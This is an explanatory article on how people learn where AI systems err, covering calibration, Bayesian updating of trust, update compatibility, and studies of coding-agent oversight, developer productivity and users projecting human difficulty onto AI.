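# How people learn when an AI system is right: users, overseers and systematic errors

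## What it means to know when an AI system is right

People who use an AI system seldom know beforehand which of its answers to believe. They learn whether a few answers were correct and must decide from that short record how far to believe the rest. Doctors who consult a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital face this problem, as do programmers who accept suggestions from a coding assistant. Overseers, the people or institutions that must judge whether an AI system's work is correct or acceptable, face it too, often with less chance to check.

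An AI system's errors often cluster on certain kinds of cases, so knowing when it is right takes more than one overall accuracy figure. A systematic error is an error that recurs on an identifiable kind of case and does not average out over repeated use. A system's reliability profile is how often it is right on each kind of case. Its error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

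*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents the error boundary as a function *f*, which takes an input *x* and the system's output *h(x)* and returns "true" if that output is the correct action and "false" otherwise. The user has a mental model of this boundary, *m*, which returns "true" for the inputs on which the user expects the system to be right. Where *m* and *f* differ, the user either accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a correct one. The user and the system may also have different information. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record does not show, while the system has test results that the doctor has not read. An error that follows a regular pattern in the system's inputs can therefore look random to the user, so whether a kind of case is "identifiable" depends partly on what the user knows.

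### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual in some way.

| Kind of question | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Unusual | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 902 | 98 | 90.2% |

The overall accuracy is 90.2%, but the accuracy on each kind of question is different. A user who knows only the overall figure will be about 90% confident in an answer to an unusual question, even though such answers are wrong 80% of the time.

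A second system that is right 90.2% of the time on every kind of question has the same score but needs quite different handling. Someone with time to check 100 answers can check the first system's answers to unusual questions and catch 80 of its 98 errors, but checking any 100 of the second system's answers will catch only about ten. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the second system's accuracy to about 97%, provided its errors are independent across attempts. This doesn't help the first system on the unusual questions if it gives the same wrong answer every time. If each attempt instead has an independent 20% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 10% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

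Evaluators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software, face the same gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. One of their twelve measures, a consistency score, does distinguish them. They run each task several times, compute (2*r* − 1)² from the success rate *r* on that task, and average over tasks. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks scores 1, while one with a 10% chance of failing any task scores 0.64, though both succeed 90% of the time. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a term they use to cover more than how accuracy varies by kind of case.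 A high consistency score means that any failures tend to recur on the same tasks, but users also need somebody to work out what those tasks have in common.

An update that raises an AI system's overall accuracy can still leave its user worse off. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe an imaginary doctor who works for a year with a readmission predictor that is 95% accurate and learns that its advice on elderly patients is sound. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and keeps following the advice on those patients.

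### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the vocabulary for judging whether a person trusts a machine too much or too little comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

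Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Three properties describe how well a person's trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a very good system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity means having separate expectations for separate functions, and temporal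 specificity means revising expectations as the system's capability rises and falls.

The 1,000 questions show why calibration in this sense is too weak if the person applies it to the system as a whole. A user who expects 90% accuracy on every question is almost perfectly calibrated about the total but has no functional specificity. Another user, who expects 92% on ordinary questions and 85% on unusual ones, correctly expects the system to do worse on unusual questions, but expects a gap of 7 points when the actual gap is 78. This is poor resolution, and it leads to the same decisions as the first user's, since 85% is still a reason to accept the answer. The doctor with the updated predictor lacks temporal specificity.

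When errors are systematic, calibrated trust means expecting a system to be right as often as it actually is for each kind of case that matters to the decision. A user who never meets unusual questions therefore doesn't need to estimate how often the system gets them right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly ties calibration to the system's actual capability under the conditions users meet, rather than to users' general level of trust.

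Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found only 22 empirical studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, by which they mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Counting how often people agree with a system does not measure this. The user who accepts all 1,000 answers agrees every time and is right 902 times, without telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

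Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as the goal because it assumes that someone can judge whether outputs are correct, that the standard for judging them is fixed, and that the decision's goals and options are already settled. In their example, a hiker in fog follows a program's correct advice about which path is shorter and is injured in a storm because that path has no shelter. The hiker had good reason to trust the program about length, but shelter mattered too. Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and yes-or-no questions with factual answers are well defined. Their objection has more force for open-ended advice, where there may be no agreed right answer. If a right answer exists but nobody reveals it, calibration is still meaningful, but the user has no way to achieve it.

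### Learning an accuracy from successes and failures

For the simplest case there is an exact rule. Suppose a system has one fixed accuracy that the user does not know, and the user learns after each answer whether it was right. Being told the right answer after a judgement is ground-truth feedback. The user also starts with a prior, a belief about the system's accuracy before seeing it perform. Write *p* for the mean of that prior and *S* for its weight. After a run of trials, the Beta-Bernoulli rule gives

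new estimate = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + trials)

The weight *S* acts as a number of imaginary past answers. A user with *p* = 70% and *S* = 10 begins as though the system had already given seven right answers and three wrong ones. If this user then sees ten real answers, nine of them right, the estimate becomes (7 + 9) / 20, or 80%. This is halfway between the prior of 70% and the observed 90% because the ten real answers count as much as the ten imaginary ones. A more stubborn user with the same prior mean but *S* = 40 would move only to 37/50, or 74%.

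The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the user's belief about the unknown accuracy *a* is a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to *a* to the power *Sp* − 1 times (1 − *a*) to the power *S*(1 − *p*) − 1. Each success multiplies the curve by *a*, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − *a*. The result is another Beta curve, with the number of successes added to *Sp* and the number of failures added to *S*(1 − *p*). The formula above gives its mean.

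In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) estimated the weight *S* by asking participants before each task what they would believe about the AI's accuracy if its next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Under the rule, those two beliefs differ by 1/(*S* + 1). The user in the example would say about 73% and 64%, a gap of one eleventh, so *S* = 10. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a later reanalysis, used 10 as the fallback value for many participants whose replies did not yield a usable weight. With an estimate of *S*, researchers can compare a person's actual revisions with the revisions expected under the rule. A person who moves in the right direction but by less than expected shows conservative updating.

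The rule assumes that the AI's accuracy stays fixed and that people see the outcomes. Biswas and colleagues designed their tasks to meet both conditions. They scripted the AI to have a fixed accuracy in each task (30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about images) and showed the correct answer after every trial.

Systematic errors violate the first assumption, and more data does not correct for this. Suppose the user with a 70% prior and a weight of 10 sees all 1,000 answers marked right or wrong. The estimate is (7 + 902) / 1,010, which is 90%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The user is now very sure of the average, but for unusual questions the estimate is 70 points too high. After only 100 answers, the user would have made the same error with less confidence.

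The obvious remedy is to keep a separate tally for each kind of question. Starting from the same prior, the ordinary tally reaches 889/910, or about 98%, and the unusual tally 27/110, or about 25%. Only one question in ten is unusual, and it typically takes seven unusual questions for the estimate to drop below one half, where the opposite answer is more likely to be right. The user therefore needs around 70 questions, all with ground-truth feedback, to reach that point.

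The user must also divide the questions in the right way. If unusual questions are equally common among long and short ones, someone who tallies long and short questions separately will see both tallies settle near 90% and may well conclude that the system has no weak spot.

Partial feedback can also make a user's record of the system's accuracy misleading. If users can check only the ordinary questions, the accuracy they observe approaches 98% even though the system keeps failing on other questions. Users who get no feedback have no such record and must judge the system by other means, such as how well it agrees with what they already think.

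### Following, ignoring and inverting

A person who has estimated a system's accuracy on some kind of question must still decide whether to follow, ignore or invert its next answer. Following means moving one's belief or choice towards the answer. Ignoring means believing and choosing as if there had been no answer. Inverting means believing or choosing the opposite. In ordinary talk, "distrust" covers both ignoring and inverting, which makes them easy to confuse.

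*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. Participants judged which of two policies, blue or green, was better on an imaginary planet, using news sources that each consisted of five experts. Each expert endorsed the better policy with probability 0.75 in a helpful source, 0.5 in a random source and 0.25 in an opposite source. The paper describes a person's response to a source by a slope, which is roughly how much their confidence in blue rises with each additional endorsement of blue. The slope is positive for someone who follows the source, zero for someone who ignores it and negative for someone who inverts its advice. The opposite source is in principle as informative as the helpful one, because 0.25 is as far from chance as 0.75. A source that is wrong more often than chance, like this one, is called negatively correlated.

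When a user combines the answers of such a source with their own opinion, disagreement should sometimes make them more confident. Suppose a user is 70% sure that the answer to an unusual question is yes, and the system answers no. If the system's errors do not depend on the user's and are equally common for both answers, a "no" from this system on unusual questions is four times as likely when the truth is yes as when it is no. The user's odds of 7 to 3 therefore become 28 to 3, which raises their confidence in "yes" to about 90%. On an ordinary question, where the system is right 98% of the time, the same disagreement should cut that confidence from 70% to below 5%.

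A single choice does not show whether a person ignored an answer or inverted it. Somebody who ignores a "no" and already thinks the answer is yes will choose yes, and so will somebody who inverts the "no". Telling them apart takes many cases, or a record of what the person believed before seeing the answer. Researchers have studied which response people choose when a source is wrong so often that people would do better to invert its answers. They have used artificial news sources, such as those of Schulz and colleagues, and the conversational assistants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

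Someone who follows the system on all 1,000 questions gets 902 right. Following it on the ordinary questions and guessing blindly on the unusual ones gives 932 right on average, and inverting its answers to the unusual ones gives 962. A person with some knowledge of the subject would do better than guessing, but would have to answer more than 80% of the unusual questions correctly to do better than inverting the system's answers.

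Inverting is also the riskiest of the three if the user is unsure where the error boundary lies. If some of the questions that the user marks as unusual are really ordinary, the system's accuracy on the marked questions is a mixture of 20% and 98%, and it falls below one half only if more than about 62% of them are truly unusual. If the share is lower, the user would do better to follow the system everywhere than to invert the marked answers. Inverting also helps less when a question has more than two options. With four possible answers, a source that is right 20% of the time leaves 80% to be split among the other three, or about 27% each if nothing else separates them, which is only slightly better than the 25% chance of a blind guess.

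## Learning where a system fails through repeated use

Users can find a system's error boundary by noticing which of its answers turn out wrong and looking for what they have in common. This idea goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* and its companion paper on updates, both from 2019. Their experiments used a simulated AI system with planned errors, and they predate today's conversational assistants and coding agents. They still matter because the experimenters knew exactly where the boundary lay and could compare it with what people learned.

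### A game with a known error boundary

Bansal and colleagues built a web-based game in which the player decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. A simulated AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16, so accepting pays only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

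Bansal and colleagues decided at random which objects were defective, so players could not learn to tell which ones were defective. Players could only learn which visible features, such as shape, colour and size, went with Marvin's errors. For each version of the game, they hired 25 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

On average, players' earnings moved closer to those of a perfectly informed player over the rounds. In one player's game, for example, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the player stopped accepting Marvin's advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones, and lost more money. The player then learned to override Marvin on small blue circles, mistakenly accepted its advice on another small red one, and finally worked out that colour was irrelevant.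 Most of this player's mistakes came before round 45. A player can also make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on all small objects. This is harder to notice because the player occasionally misses out on 4 cents instead of losing 16.

Bansal and colleagues varied how complex the boundary was. In the simple version, Marvin erred on one combination of features, such as red squares. In the complex version, it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles, and players earned less. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. But they earned more when a single combination had an added condition, such as "small blue squares" instead of "blue squares", even though the pattern was longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute the gain to the errors becoming more specific.

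They also varied how consistent the errors were. The table lists the four versions and the average pay for accepting Marvin's advice on objects that fit the error pattern and on objects that don't.

| Errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Average pay for accepting, pattern | Average pay for accepting, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
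| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In all four versions, the best policy is to accept the advice except on objects that fit the pattern. When Marvin never erred outside the pattern, the share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100% as the game went on, though less consistent errors made the pattern harder to learn. When Marvin sometimes erred on other objects too, the share stayed close to 50%. This poor result may reflect weak incentives as well as difficulty in learning. Scattered errors outside the pattern make it harder to see, but they also make it less worth finding, since a player in that version who always pressed "compute" gave up only 1 cent on each object outside the pattern.

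These results probably overstate how well the average user learns where a system fails. To remove spam, Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, who may have included people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. The players also had two advantages that a doctor or a programmer lacks: feedback after every decision, and a short list of features that could always describe the true pattern. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little prior research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

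### When an update moves the errors

An update that makes a system more accurate can still hurt users who have learned where the old version fails. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the same game by replacing Marvin halfway through 150 rounds with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some players, the new version made errors only where the old one had, for instance on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it made new errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly. Players in the first group earned more than they would have without an update. Players who faced new errors earned less than they would have without one, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

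Under the game's payoffs, an update can make knowledge of the old version worse than no knowledge. Before the update, a player who knows the error boundary perfectly accepts only the 80% of recommendations that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update fixes every old error but introduces new ones on 15% of objects. A player who keeps to the old boundary now presses "compute" unnecessarily on 20% of objects, accepts correct advice on 65% and accepts wrong advice on 15%, earning an average of 0.2 cents per object. A player who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would earn 1 cent.

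Bansal and colleagues borrowed a term from software engineering for updates that avoid this problem. An update is backward compatible if the new version is right on every case that the old version got right. For updates that fall short of this, they define a compatibility score:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (number of cases both versions get right) / (number of cases the old version gets right)

Here *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one. The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors and 0 if the new version fails on everything the old one got right. For a particular user, it is enough that the new version is right in the cases where the old one was right and the user trusted it. An update with a score of 1 meets this weaker condition for every user.

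Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions were better in every case, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the lowest-scoring case, a program that predicted hospital deaths, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old version had got right, even though overall performance had improved from 0.68 to 0.77 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A first version trained on only 200 examples is unusually crude, so these scores may exaggerate how many new errors of this kind an update to a mature product would introduce.

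Developers can train an updated system to make fewer new errors. A program normally learns by minimising a loss *L*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues instead minimised *L* + *λD*, where *D* is an extra loss counted only on cases that the old version got right and *λ* sets its weight. At moderate settings, they could make updates more compatible with little drop in performance, but increasing compatibility further reduced performance more.

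An update can be dangerous even when its compatibility score is high, because the score averages over all cases. Suppose the old version of the imaginary doctor's readmission predictor judges 950 of 1,000 patients correctly, and the updated version judges 980 correctly. If all 20 of the new version's errors are on elderly patients whom the old version judged correctly, both versions are right on 930 patients and the score is 930/950, or 98%. But if only 100 of the patients are elderly, the new version is wrong on one in five of them, and the doctor has learned to rely on the predictor for these patients. Compatibility, like accuracy, needs to be reported separately for each kind of case.

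### Expecting one general ability

Marvin's players started out knowing nothing about Marvin, but people who meet a real AI system usually have expectations about it, including how its ability in one area relates to its ability in another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these expectations with 203 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on four topics: art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Kelly and colleagues chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference in the estimates came from what the workers believed about AI.

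Two thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each set. The rest never did, and they expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, but another person by only 0.8. Workers who saw the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

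Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find out whether workers kept separate expectations for each topic. The method treats a score as depending on the difference between ability and difficulty. They applied it to the scores workers expected, so "ability" here meant the ability a worker believed the partner had. A model with a separate ability for each topic predicted the workers' later estimates better than a model with a single ability, which means the workers noticed that their partners were better at some topics than others.

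Workers noticed less variation in ability across topics in AI systems than in people. Their estimates of the AI systems' abilities were much more strongly correlated across topics than their estimates of the human partners' abilities, although the two groups' true strengths and weaknesses were nearly the same. This was clearest after the first round with the less accurate AI systems. Workers had expected too much of these systems overall and lowered their estimates on all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had been underestimating the systems on mathematics and video games. By the fourth round, their estimates for each topic were still close to the overall average.

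Lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the fourth round, the workers had seen results for 36 questions on each topic. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, someone who gave their prior a weight of 10 and kept a separate tally for each topic would have moved almost four fifths (36/46) of the way from their prior to the observed accuracy. But workers had to remember four running scores for their partner and four for themselves, and people who think of an AI system as having one general ability have little reason to do so. They will take success on one kind of question as evidence about the others, and so overestimate the system where it is weak.

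The study covers one kind of task and language models from before 2023. It is an open question whether people still expect AI abilities to be so uniform after years of seeing chatbots succeed and fail.

### People who use coding agents every day

An hour or two of trivia gives people little time to get to know a system. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent writes and edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action, but users could turn on "auto-approve" to let it work without asking. They could also interrupt it at any time.

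Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work as it goes, stepping in when something looks wrong.

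These figures are consistent with users having learned where the agent fails, but they could have other explanations. As Anthropic points out, experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more intervention, and part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people gradually changing a default setting they disliked. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who found the tool useful enough to keep using it. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so a person's 750th session came months after their tenth and may have involved a better model.

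Boredom is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that approving can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether this is happening, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests deserve approval, careful and careless users will approve at about the same rate.

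The data don't record whether the agent was making a mistake when a user stepped in, or when nobody did. A user who has learned where the agent fails should interrupt often on those kinds of work and rarely elsewhere, while a user who is just more impatient would interrupt more on everything. The reasons for interruptions help somewhat. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But Claude, the agent's own underlying model, sorted the interruptions into these groups, and a correction shows only that the user caught something, not how many mistakes they missed.

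Other Anthropic data cover actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. Of the actions on the simplest tasks, 87% had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. One might expect the reverse if people learned where agents are most likely to fail and concentrated their attention there. However, approving each step of a long task is impractical, and experienced users may give agents more of the complex work.

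Data from after August 2026 will be even harder to interpret, because that month Anthropic made auto mode, which lets the agent proceed without most of these requests, the default on several of its plans. A user who then lets the agent run freely may have learned to trust it or may never have changed the setting.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each one. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated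 that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

These programmers saw plenty of the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. They also knew their work well enough that their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how the tool affected their speed.

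The kind of feedback they received may explain this. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether a piece of code works, but never finds out how long the same task would have taken without AI. Comparing averages is little help to one programmer, because each did only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. The programmers expected the tasks without AI to take 106 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about an hour. If one person's tasks vary that much, the average of eight tasks and the average of seven will typically differ by about half an hour through luck alone, which is more than the 20 minutes that a 19% slowdown would add.

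Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, the code editor through which most participants used AI. The one programmer with more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second programmer later reported having had over 100 hours of experience all along, and including that person's tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether long experience makes the tools more useful, let alone whether it corrects users' beliefs about them.

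The programmers judged AI's effect on particular kinds of task more accurately than its overall effect. They said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work and least where they were expert, and the measured slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar, though the evidence for this is moderate. In Lee and See's terms, they seem to have had some resolution, since they could tell which tasks suited the tool better, but poor calibration, since they put the overall benefit far too high.

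After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. This isn't strong evidence of a mistake, because some said that working with AI took less effort, and a programmer may reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring. The trial shows that a confident belief about a tool's value can go uncorrected through months of use. But it measured speed, not whether the programmers knew when an answer was right, so it doesn't show that they accepted code they should have rejected.

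METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones used newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers this weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

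This problem for the experiment also shows that the programmers had formed beliefs about which tasks the AI was good at, and that these beliefs were strong enough to determine which tasks they submitted. It is unknown whether the beliefs were correct, because the programmers kept the tasks on which they expected the most help out of the trial.

### How quickly learned beliefs go out of date

The two METR trials began about half a year apart, and the estimate for the returning programmers changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. Anyone who concluded from the first result that AI tools slow experts down would have been out of date within a year. Beliefs that users form through their own experience can become outdated in the same way.

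METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. A programmer might usefully learn that an agent usually fails on anything that would take a person more than two hours, but at that rate the limit would be about 20 hours after a year. The time horizon is an average over METR's own tasks, so the programmer can't use it to work out which two-hour tasks the new version still gets wrong.

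The harm done by an outdated belief about where a system fails depends on how its errors have changed. If each new version only fixes old errors, users who keep the old belief will do work that the system could have done, or check answers that no longer need checking. They waste time, but they don't accept more wrong answers than before. If a new version also makes errors where the old one was right, users will accept those errors because they learned to trust the system there. A rising time horizon is compatible with either case, because it doesn't show whether the new version still succeeds on the tasks that the old one could do.

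People do adjust, at least when they use a system constantly. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, and the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users worked for the developer and were unusually well informed, and they may have intervened less simply because there was less to correct.

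A long record of experience can slow this adjustment down. Suppose a user has seen 100 answers on some kind of task, of which 20 were right, and a new version now gets 90% of them right. If the user adds the new results to the old ones, their estimate of the system's accuracy will rise above one half only after more than 75 new answers. If they instead treat the update as a reason to doubt the old record, and give that record the weight of only ten answers, their estimate will pass one half after about eight. But if the update left that kind of task unchanged, a user who discounts the past this heavily gives up most of what they had learned. Both calculations assume that the user keeps trying the system on the task. Someone who stopped giving it that kind of work after the early failures will see no new results, and will keep the old belief until something else prompts them to try again.

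## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

A user who sees an AI system make a mistake may stop giving it that kind of work, and sometimes other kinds too. How far the doubt spreads depends partly on how easy the task looked. An applicant for an accounting job who gets a simple sum wrong loses more credibility than one who gets a difficult tax question wrong, because good accountants rarely get simple sums wrong.

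Human projection is the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI systems. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) built a mathematical model of human projection and tested it in two laboratory experiments and a third experiment in which parents chose whether to use a real chatbot.

### Judging ability from one answer

In the model, a person or an AI system has a single level of ability *θ* within a field such as mathematics. Each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success *p*(*θ*, *δ*) rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. The standard curves of item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues applied to trivia scores, have these properties.

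Suppose an observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20% right. Using Bayes' theorem, the observer can draw the following conclusions about the solver from a single answer.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
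|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

A weak solver is five times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. Failing an easy problem is therefore stronger evidence that a solver is weak, but the Beta-Bernoulli rule counts every failure equally.

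This reasoning is sound as long as "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the solver in question. Users know roughly what people find difficult but have little idea what an AI system finds difficult, so they may borrow the human scale. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × true AI difficulty

where *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). They derive the formula by assuming that a user starts from human difficulty and corrects it with a vague impression of how the AI system does. The vaguer the impression, the larger *λ* is. They don't call projection a bias, because relying on a familiar scale may be reasonable for somebody who knows almost nothing about the system.

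Judging an AI system by what people find hard is misleading when its performance is unrelated to human difficulty. If a system solves 80% of problems at every level of difficulty, failing on an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing on a hard one. A user who expects the system to find hard what people find hard will still lose too much confidence when it fails on an easy problem, and gain too much when it solves a hard one.

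### Predicting answers to school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, based on about 40 answers per problem. The adults solved around 95% of the easiest tenth of problems and 21% of the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

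They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, though its accuracy hardly varied. Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while the other group's predictions explained 39% of the variation in how many people solved each problem. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a single right-or-wrong result is harder to predict than an average over many people.

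With each extra point of human difficulty, participants' expected success rate fell by 0.66 percentage points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as somebody very good at mathematics, who rarely fails except on the hardest problems. Dreyfuss and Raux found this more plausible than the explanation that people only half project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for a person was 0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT.

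This expectation is more accurate for some AI systems than for others. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4 solved nearly all the easy problems and did only slightly worse on hard ones. Bard's accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each point of human difficulty, which is close to the decline that participants wrongly expected of ChatGPT.

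The next test measured how one answer changes people's expectations. Participants predicted ChatGPT's success on one of the ten hardest problems, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their prediction. Seeing a success raised their confidence by about 13 points more when the problem they saw was one of the hardest than when it was one of the easiest. Seeing a failure lowered their confidence by about 5 points more when that problem was easy than when it was hard.

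Projection may not explain all of the 13 points. Participants were always predicting the result on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have influenced them more partly because the two problems were similar. The 5-point difference after a failure is smaller but harder to explain without projection, because similarity should make people react more strongly to a failure on a hard problem, and participants reacted more strongly to a failure on an easy one.

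### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux show that repeated experience may not correct a mistaken first impression of an AI if people fully project human difficulty onto it and never question that assumption. In their second experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

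A manager might believe that one scale of ability covers both easy and hard problems. If the manager gives the AI only hard problems and it does far better than people, the manager concludes that it has higher ability, expects it to do better on easy problems too, and hands those over as well.

The AI then solves only 66% of the easy problems, the same rate as on the hard ones, which should be a warning. No single level of ability fits both results, so the manager settles on the level that fits best overall. Under the usual curve of item response theory, that level implies success rates of about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both are above the human rates, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything. More results make the manager more confident in these wrong estimates.

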